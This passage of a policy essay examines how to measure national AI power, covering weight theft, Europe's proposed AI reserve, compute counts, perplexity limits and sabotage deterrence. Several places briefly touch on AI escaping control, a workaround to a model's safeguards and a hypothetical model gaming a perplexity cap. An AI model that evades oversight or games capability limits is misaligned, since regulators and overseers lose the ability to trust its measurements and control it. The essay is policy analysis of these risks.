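Otherwise a copy soon becomes outdated. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026. By November 11 its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a record on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A thief who took Fable 5.1 on its first day would have held the latest version for about ten weeks at most. The stolen model would still work as well as before, which may be enough for translation or software work. It would lose value much sooner against rivals who keep improving, as in a contest between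 hackers and defenders.

Theft would bring the most if the target were an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot distill it and no public model matches it. The thief would also take on the problem of controlling the model, which its developers have reportedly failed to solve.

In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. Each level describes the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

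1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making a modest effort
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' top-priority operations

RAND judged that the fifth level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Companies have improved their security since, but they have not claimed to reach that level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its best model and said they were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company. Its revised safety policy of February 2026 still cited RAND's judgment about the fifth level. Its recent decision to delay a training run for security reasons suggests that it thought its defenses were behind its models. A government judging the balance should allow for the chance that a determined rival could get hold of an American model, including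 an unreleased one.

### Does copying make chips matter less?

If anyone can have a nearly current model for free, a state's chip factories and research laboratories matter little for some important uses, because those uses need very few copies of the model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. For an operation of that kind, a small state with a few dozen chips may be as dangerous as a large one.

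The opposite view is that copying makes chips decisive, because states with the same model differ only in how many copies they can run. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, so it could run roughly seven times as many copies of the Chinese model K3.1 Pro as China could. Open releases by Chinese companies help countries with spare chips, including some in Europe, more than countries without them.

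Chips can also partly make up for a weaker model. The British and American institutes tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed model did so in seven out of ten. If K3's attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

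1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes 70 percent at the twelfth attempt. A state using K3 would need about twelve times as many attempts to match one by the better model. One success in ten is too few to trust the exact number, and a real defender might notice the first failure. But a state with a weaker model needs more chips to get the same result, and China has fewer.

Repeated attempts and extra copies are of little use when a model can't do the task at all. In a separate test, the institutes tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 cases, and K3 never did. A lag of a few months could therefore matter a great deal in the months after a new skill first appears.

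A state that copies a frontier model doesn't need to train its own, which would take a large cluster and years of experience. Copying does little to shorten the time needed to get chips, data centers and electricity, so a state with few chips still has to wait for more, even if it has a good model. A state that has plenty of chips but no good model can turn them into fielded capability within days of a good release.

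## The proposal that Europe hold AI capacity in reserve

Europe has good engineers and some chips, but it depends on American companies for the best AI models. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe can accept this dependence if it prepares to build its own model quickly in case it loses access. That model would need to be "good enough" but would not have to match the best. They call this capacity "AI latency," borrowing from nuclear strategy, and name Japan as the clearest example of nuclear latency.

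Ward-Jackson and McBride reject two other strategies. The first, EuroStack, would give Europe its own version of every layer of digital technology, from chips to software. They cite an estimate that this would take $300 billion and ten years, and think Europe can't afford it. The second, proposed by the economist Luis Garicano, is for Europe to concentrate on using AI widely and leave frontier development to others. They consider this economically rational but object that Europe would have nothing to fall back on in a crisis.

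Their own plan has five elements:

- a permanent lab that distills, fine-tunes and repeatedly adapts the leading open-weight models, as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION program has done with Llama and Qwen
- shared datasets, and enough compute on European soil for serious training
- engineers who know every stage of the work, from preparing data to safety testing
- open-source AI in government offices, which would switch between models often enough to manage it in an emergency
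- an agreed trigger, such as sudden export restrictions, for expanding the program or building a full-scale model

Ward-Jackson and McBride would start with a coalition of willing countries, each with its own national base. France has the AI company Mistral, Germany has an agency that maintains open-source software, and Britain could enlarge its AI Security Institute. They don't say how much compute the plan needs or how soon the replacement has to be ready.

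### Eighteen days in June

The proposal appeared on May 11, 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to comply by switching off both models for every customer. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the workaround minor.

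The British government asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance," The Next Web (2026) reports. The European Commission appealed to Washington to cooperate (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026), while French leaders wanted their government to speed up its support for Mistral. Washington lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

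The order showed that even close allies can lose access overnight. But it was a mild test of the proposal, because most European users could have switched to Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed available. If Washington had cut off every American model, only a substitute that was already running would have helped much within 18 days.

### Europe's compute

Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by a group of AI policy thinkers. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) gives the same figure for the EU. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, 5 percent would be about a million.

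In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) count only 123,000 H100-equivalents operating in Europe at the start of 2026, and 1.4 million in the United States. Their American figure is about a tenth of what Epoch AI's estimates imply, so they must be leaving out much of the stock in both places. The sources agree more closely on the ratio, with European compute at 7 to 9 percent of American compute.

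By RAND's count, Mistral had at most 123,000 H100-equivalents in Europe, and surely far fewer, because that total includes other owners' chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the time. Mistral plans a large campus in France, one of the few big projects that dominate the forecasts. The ten largest projects account for more than half of Europe's planned capacity, according to AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026).

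The EU's main plan is to support up to seven "AI gigafactories," which are very large data centers. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000. If those 600,000 chips were as fast as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would provide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Nvidia makes this year.

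The AI gigafactories won't be ready soon. Bidding was due to close in November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of December 3 and February 4. Agence Europe reports that winners must start operating within 18 months of signing and install at least 25,000 processors in the first phase. If they sign in mid-2027, the first phase would open by the end of 2028. The second phase is less certain because the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion towards the headline investment of €30 billion, and any more EU money depends on its next long-term budget.

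Europe 2031 projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise to 8 percent in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5, because other regions are building too.

### How long a replacement would take

The estimates below are rough. They assume that Europe already has the chips for each job.

| Situation when access ends | Time to a usable model |
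|---|---|
| An open model is already downloaded | about an hour |
| A working lab adapts an open model | 3–6 months for a large improvement |
| A working lab trains a new model | 12–18 months |
| Europe has to create the lab first | about 3 years |

The second row is based on Moonshot's release of the much improved Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. A European lab that hadn't built the original model would probably need longer, though it could fine-tune a model for one ministry's documents in a few weeks.

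The third row draws on an EU competition to train a new European model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offers the winner up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. The model should have the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, a minimum that is a seventh of K3.1 Pro's total. Europe might therefore spend a year training a model weaker than one it could download for free. That would make sense only if open releases had stopped, or if Europeans didn't trust the available models.

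For the last row, a German government program gives an idea of how long it takes to create a lab. SPRIND, the country's agency for breakthrough innovation, is funding ten teams for 24 months from July 2026. In autumn 2028 it will choose up to three, which should then be ready to raise €1 billion each and start scaling up, and their first large models would come later.

### The scarcest input

Cunningham's figures imply that the final training run for a model on the scale of K3 would take about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia GB300s. If that run is a fifth of the project's computing, the whole project would take about 30 million chip-hours, which a gigafactory with 25,000 such chips could supply in 50 days.

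Running the model for many people takes far more. Scaled up to Europe, the earlier estimates for K3.1 Pro imply:

- a chatbot for all 450 million people in the EU: about 240,000 H100-equivalents
- nonstop agents for 1 percent of them: about 530,000 H100-equivalents

Europe's million H100-equivalents would be enough to serve the chatbot users and run the agents if Europe could divert three quarters of them from other work. With the 123,000 in the RAND count, it could serve only half the chatbot users and run no agents. Running agents nonstop for a year for just a million people would take about eight times as much computing as developing the model.

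The scarcest input is therefore installed chips that Europeans control. Engineers come next, since a few experienced teams can adapt a model for everyone.

interface, a European technology policy institute, objects that the Commission's plans seem to treat a lack of compute as the main reason Europe lags in AI. That is a fair criticism of a plan to catch up with American companies, which also have more capital and customers. It matters less for a reserve, because demand for the substitute would arrive all at once on the day American models became unavailable.

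Andersson Lipcsey and Negele suggest distributed training, in which data centers far apart train one model together. This would let Europe combine sites that are too small or too short of power to train a frontier model alone. But it wouldn't add any chips, and copies of a finished model can already run at separate sites.

### A model that goes out of date

A bomb design from decades ago would still work, but the best AI models keep improving. If Europe had to keep the same open model for a year after losing access, Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months would grow by 12. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for task lengths, that gives

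ratio of task lengths = 2^((4.4 + 12) ÷ 5.5) ≈ 8

The best American model could do tasks eight times as long as Europe's, compared with 1.7 times on the day of the cut.

Ward-Jackson and McBride's answer is the permanent lab, which would adapt each new generation of open models instead of storing one. They also aim only to "keep the lights on in a crisis." An old model can do that for everyday work, but not for defense against hackers.

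The proposal depends on foreign companies, mostly Chinese ones, continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, the lab couldn't turn to distilling closed American models once Europe had lost access to them. It would have to collect any material it wanted from those models beforehand.

### American chips in a European reserve

Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories will run on American chips. CDE Almería, a European documentation center in Spain, reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Those letters would be of little use if Washington banned the exports. The Commission expects demand from the gigafactories to encourage European chip design and, eventually, manufacturing, but that won't help a reserve this decade.

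Ward-Jackson and McBride accept that Europe will continue to depend on foreign technology. The best defense of their plan is that installed chips keep working after deliveries stop. An export ban would stop Europe's capacity from growing, whereas an order like the one in June can end access to a model within hours. Because the world's AI capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year, Europe's share would fall from 5 percent to little more than 2 percent within a year of a ban, but its existing services could continue.

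This holds only for data centers that Europeans operate. An American cloud company would have to obey an American order, even at a data center in Frankfurt. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to American technology. A government should therefore leave American-run data centers out of its reserve unless it has a workable plan for taking them over.

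### Who decides that there is a crisis

Ward-Jackson and McBride warn that Europe will be paralyzed if its governments haven't agreed in advance on what counts as a crisis. They want an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But NATO decides by consensus, so copying Article 5 would not remove the need for agreement. In June, London sought an exemption while Brussels appealed for cooperation, so a common decision might not have come quickly.

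The proposed coalition of the willing is a better answer to the problem of getting 27 governments to agree. Such groups are already forming. Eighteen EU members have signed the agreement to buy computing time from the gigafactories together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research lab with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Luxembourg and the Netherlands were not among the eighteen, so the willing countries vary from project to project.

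Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab has over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. It would have 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French report. If these were GB300 hours, they would cover about three projects on the scale of K3. But the lab's job is to study new kinds of AI, so it would need a different mandate to maintain a fallback.

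Governments could also reduce the number of decisions they must make jointly. An office that regularly switches models can move to an open one without anyone's approval. The coalition would need a common trigger only for the expensive steps, such as diverting a gigafactory from its customers or training a new model.

### Those who want more and those who want less

*AI latency* is too modest for people who think Europe needs the best models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of middle powers could build frontier models and must do so to protect its members' security and prosperity. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, which would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is about as much as the whole gigafactory program, most of which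 has no firm funding yet.

Europe 2031's ambitious alternative is for Europe to host 15 percent of world compute by 2031, or about 56 gigawatts. It argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a region that hosts so much of their companies' computing. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment and buildings, the 35 gigawatts beyond current plans would cost roughly a trillion dollars, though much of the money could come from American companies. The Future Society doubts that hosting this capacity would guarantee Europe leverage, since chips and models would remain under foreign control and Europe might not act together.

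The case for putting adoption first is that Europe would gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from an expensive race. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) weighed that choice and found the EU's supercomputers poorly suited to AI models. In November 2026 the EU's envoy for industrial AI called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), but no gigafactory is likely to be running by then.

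The parts of Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan that fit an adoption strategy are the easiest to defend. Government offices that can switch models and a lab that adapts open ones would be useful every day and would cost little compared with a frontier lab. Their promise of a full-scale new model in a crisis is much harder to defend, because building one would take a year or more even with the chips in place, and it might be no better than the open model it replaced.

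### How far the comparison with Japan goes

Japan and Europe could both draw on civilian industry, skilled people and materials to build something they have chosen not to build. Both rely on the United States instead, Japan for nuclear protection and Europe for frontier models. Ward-Jackson and McBride describe Japan's capacity as deliberate, which historians dispute. A European reserve would certainly be deliberate, so in Levite and Dalton's terms it would be hedging rather than latency.

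The comparison is weaker on deterrence, which Ward-Jackson and McBride list among the benefits. With a bomb, Japan could threaten to punish an attacker. In terms of Fuhrmann's argument, a European substitute model could only reduce what another government gained by cutting Europe off. That would have made no difference in June, when Washington was apparently worried about a security flaw and wasn't trying to extract anything from Europe.

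Japan also has to leave its option unused, because building a bomb would break its treaty commitments and alarm its neighbors. Europe can use its adapted models every day, and those already running in its ministries are fielded capability.

Europe's shortage is almost the opposite of Japan's. Japan has no known warhead but far more plutonium than it would need to build them, while Europe can download a finished model but lacks the chips to run enough copies. Plutonium also keeps for decades, whereas Europe would have to replace its chips about every five years and, for now, would need the US government's permission to buy them.

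## At which layer to measure a balance: the cases compared

An analyst comparing two rivals has to choose which layer of AI power to measure. The choice matters because conversion times in the ten cases so far range from under an hour to many years.

| Case | Latent resource | Fielded capability | Conversion time | Bottleneck | Exposure to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 44 tons of separated plutonium, enrichment, rockets | no nuclear weapons | 6 months to 2 years for one device (most estimates) | warhead work, political will | low while it shows restraint and has American protection |
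| Iran, May 2025 | ten weapons' worth of uranium at 60 percent | missiles, no nuclear weapons | under a week for the uranium, months to a year for a device | building the warhead | high: bombed in 2025 and 2026 |
| American aircraft | the world's largest industry | under 3,000 military aircraft in 1940 | 27 months to a rate of 50,000 a year | machine tools, then materials, then labor | very low |
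| Germany and the Soviet Union | economies of equal size in 1938 | more Soviet than German weapons in 1942 | about 1.5 years (Soviet), nearly 5 (German) | organization of production | high for both |
| TSMC in Arizona | five more planned factories | one working factory | 4.5 years from announcement | machines and tuning, then packaging and memory | low in Arizona, high in Taiwan |
| China's AI chips | electricity, engineers, chipmakers | 5 to 14 percent of world compute | past 2030 to reach Nvidia's 2026 output | high-bandwidth memory, then lithography | mostly to export controls |
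| Gigawatt data centers | electricity, land, chips on order | a few running campuses | 16 to 29 months | grid connections and power equipment | high: large, fixed and visible from space |
| Installed compute and internal models | chips in other uses, unreleased models | commercial and military services | weeks in principle | owners' consent, law, control of the models | high for large sites, lower for scattered copies |
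| Copied models | published weights, spare chips | any copy already running | under an hour | chips | low for the weights, which anyone can store |
| Europe's reserve | engineers, 5 percent of world compute | mostly American models | an hour to 3 years | chips that Europeans control | high: Washington can cut access overnight |

The easiest resource to count, such as Japan's plutonium or Iran's uranium, often wasn't the one that limited the speed of conversion. These ten cases aren't a random sample, and neither Japan nor Iran has built a bomb, so an average of the conversion times would mean little.

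### Chips, models, use or net resources

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argued in 2025 for measuring the balance by counting chips. He expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones but thought the lasting American advantage was total compute, which determines how many copies of its models a country can run and how many experiments its laboratories can try. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI agents to turn capital into labor. A country's power would then depend on how capable its agents are and how many chips it has to run them on.

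A correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its test scores supports the emphasis on chips. But that correlation covers a thousandfold range of compute, so it is weak evidence of how two rivals with similar amounts compare. Epoch AI also points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a chip count understates the capability of a country with unusually good engineers.

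The argument for counting models is that extra copies can't always replace a missing skill. Kimi K3, for example, always failed at attacking Chrome. A government that fears one particular attack should care more about its rival's best model than about the rival's average.

Counting use makes sense if organizations take years to adapt to a technology, as Ding argues. Use is also the hardest of these to measure, since satellite images can show a data center's cooling equipment but not who its customers are. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among customers, research and safeguards, and that independent auditors check the figures. Their aim is to slow AI research, but the disclosures would also help anyone measuring a balance.

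The political scientist Michael Beckley would count net resources. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that gross measures such as GDP exaggerate the power of populous countries, which must spend much of what they produce on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. As a rough correction he multiplies GDP by GDP per head:

net resources ≈ GDP × (GDP ÷ population)

Germany and the Soviet Union are a hard test for this formula. On 1938 figures, Germany scored more than twice as high as the Soviet Union because it had a similar GDP and far fewer people, yet by 1942 the Soviet Union was building more weapons. One case can't refute an index meant for many cases, and Germany lost to a much richer coalition. But the formula leaves out how well a state organizes production, which mattered a great deal on the eastern front.

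Beckley's idea may be more useful for AI than his formula is. Most of a country's chips are already in use, and a government can redirect only what the economy can spare. For example, the one fifth of other American compute considered earlier was only 6 to 10 percent of the compute running in the country.

### How long the contest lasts

These answers differ partly because they suit contests of different lengths. Suppose that state A has 100 units of AI capability and, after one year, starts adding 20 a year. State B has only 15 units and needs four years to get its factories working, but then it adds 60 a year. The numbers are invented. Once both are growing,

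A = 100 + 20 × (t − 1)

B = 15 + 60 × (t − 4)

where t is the time in years.

| Year | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 |
| 3 | 140 | 15 |
| 5 | 180 | 75 |
| 7.6 | about 232 | about 232 |
| 10 | 280 | 375 |

A's head start decides the contest if it ends within five years, so an analyst who counted B's factories would overrate B. If the contest lasts ten years, counting only fielded units would underrate B.

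Cutting B's delay from four years to three brings the crossing point forward by 1.5 years. B loses 60 units for each year of delay and closes the gap at only 40 units a year, so the saving is 60 ÷ 40. To gain as much from a larger starting stock, B would need 75 units instead of 15. A rival would likewise hold B back more by delaying B's factories for a year than by destroying all of B's starting stock.

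B catches up even later if what counts is the total work done, as it might in research. B's total units, added up over time, don't match the other side's until about year 13.5.

The model leaves out a lot. A would probably see B's factories going up and respond by building more, banning exports or bombing the factories. Chips wear out, and a unit bought in year eight would be better than one bought in year one. Growth may also compound. The world's AI capacity has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and if A grew at that rate after its first year, it would have over 2,300 units by year five and B could never catch up by adding 60 a year.

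Still, the conversion times in the cases suggest which resources could affect a contest of a given length:

- days or weeks: models in use, and the chips that can be switched to them
- up to a year: also other installed chips, unreleased models, and data centers that are nearly finished
- one to three years: also chips and memory on order, and the electricity to run them
- longer: also chip factories, lithography machines and the supply of engineers

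Harrison's division of the Second World War into two periods fits this pattern. Over a few months, the United States' sevenfold lead in compute matters far more than China's surplus of electricity. Over ten years, the surplus could matter more if China solves its memory and lithography problems.

### Do test scores measure a model's strength?

An analyst who counts models then has to decide how to compare them. General tests become useless for this once the best models approach a perfect score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, the best score rose from 43.9 percent that year to 86.4 percent by 2023, according to Understanding AI. A model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

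Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids this by combining many tests, but similar index scores can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. In mathematics Astra set a record of 170, while in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores. The October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 had been raised to 166, a change as large as Astra's original lead.

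Models that are roughly level on an index can differ more on real work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors in November. The two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

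The October round had only 11 tasks, so complete success instead of complete failure on two of them would produce a difference of about 18 points. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

A different set of tasks reverses the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, although the researchers thought it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government. That is reasonable for investors, but a defense ministry would want its own tasks.

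### The argument over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favors a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, the long first stage of its training. The developer then gives it new text and calculates

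log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would score log 2, or about 0.69.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behavior better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea.

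Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take seven weeks at the new rate, compared with 11 months at the old one, which leaves little time to reach an agreement. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

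Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to push reinforcement learning harder, and that they could use the delay to find better ways to train.

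OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A foreign government that tracked only perplexity would have thought OpenAI barely advanced from 2023 to late 2025.

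Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models. If it does, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

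Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict and the score looks better. Scoring per character instead of per token would remove that distortion, and an outside body could test every company's models on the same text.

Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

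They support a limit anyway, but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. These unused methods would be latent power that doesn't show up in satellite images or customs records. A company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. Perplexity would also be least informative during such a pause, because capped models would all score about the same while their developers' unused knowledge grew.

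### Gross Domestic Intelligence

A group at Stanford has tried to combine several layers in one number. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, define a country's Gross Domestic Intelligence as

GDI = IPW × min(PA, PC)

IPW is intelligence per watt, the amount of useful work that models and chips get from each unit of power. PA is the power that the country can deliver to AI, and PC is the power that its chips would draw at full load. The smaller of the two sets the limit, as in the bottleneck formula for chip production. The paper concludes that China is short of chips and the United States is short of power. This agrees with the earlier estimates of how much power Huawei's and Nvidia's new chips need.

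The formula describes well what a country can run now, but it gives no value to a surplus. China's spare electricity adds nothing to its GDI, and neither would another 100 gigawatts. If the United States then allowed large chip exports, China's GDI could jump within months. An analyst interested in latent power would have to calculate GDI twice, once with today's bottleneck and once without it.

Intelligence per watt is also hard to define. The authors claim that the United States could raise its GDI two- to fourfold by sending easy questions to the AI chips in 70 to 80 million personal computers, though these would add only 30 to 40 percent to the computing power of American data centers. Most of the claimed gain comes from using smaller models, which the authors say correctly answer 88.7 percent of single questions in chat and reasoning. The calculation counts answers without weighting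 them by difficulty.

It also does not cover agents, which need much more computing. Households and businesses own the computers, so a government would have to persuade or compel millions of owners instead of a few cloud companies.

### Why there is no breakout time for AI

AI has no single finished product like a bomb, so its conversion time may be an hour or ten years, depending on which model a state is trying to run and how many copies of it.

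The best models also improve while a state is catching up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A state that takes three years to match today's best model will then be three years behind the frontier.

Most latent AI assets are also in daily use. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips the way they track enriched uranium. That makes sense for keeping large numbers of chips away from terrorists. But a country that enriches uranium to 60 percent has few peaceful reasons to do so, while one that buys a million chips may only want better advertising. Other governments can learn little about its intentions from the purchase. The buyer would also find it hard to show the restraint on which Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence depends, because it can't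 leave the chips unused without giving up most of their value.

### What a lead can buy

Even a large and correctly measured lead might not let one nuclear power dominate another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that whether it does depends on secure second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Between states that have them, Winter-Levy says, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

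AI could remove this limit if it let a state find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that control them, or shoot down nearly every missile. Winter-Levy doubts that it will soon do the first. Submarines are quiet, seawater blocks radar, and a rival can use decoys and jamming. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every one. If it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 independent targets, its chance of destroying them all would be

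0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

and few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds. Lalwani concedes that a very sudden advance in AI could change the calculation, because the other side would have no time to develop countermeasures.

The argument covers only threats to a nuclear power's vital interests. An AI lead could still make a country richer, help it spy, or let it put pressure on states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Iran. The layer at which one measures the lead still matters for these purposes.

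### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that nuclear forces will keep deterring attack. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could give one state a monopoly on power, or escape that state's control and endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to attack any project that comes close to building it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the AI powers' position.

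The attacks they describe escalate in steps:

1. spying on a developer's staff and communications
2. covertly spoiling a training run or making chips fail
3. openly hacking data centers or their power plants
4. bombing them
5. threatening or attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI

They expect cyberattacks to make bombing unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can spare data centers that only serve customers.

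Protecting a data center would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual. A well-run gigawatt campus takes about two years, so an underground one might take six to ten, and a rival could sabotage it at any point during construction.

Critics have questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. In 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see each other's progress well enough to know when to strike, or could count on sabotage to work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worried that such threats would make crises less stable.

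The evidence on data centers supports the doubts about timing. Satellite images show a new site but not what its chips are used for. A company's progress can also speed up or slow down without any new construction, as OpenAI's perplexity scores suggest. Inspections would help, but a state close to a breakthrough would have the strongest reason to refuse them.

Sabotage also works better against some layers than others. Bombing a data center destroys chips and interrupts training, but a finished model survives if its owner has a copy elsewhere, and copying a model can take minutes. An attacker would have to act before training ended, much as Israel had to act before Iran finished a weapon.

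Secrecy is a further problem. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in covert attacks because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice. But a state that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to stop, and may start the run again.

Iran is also a poor guide to what would happen between the United States and China, because it had no nuclear weapons. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still protect its vital interests, so it has less reason to bomb a rival's data centers. Bombing them would also mean attacking the territory of a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.
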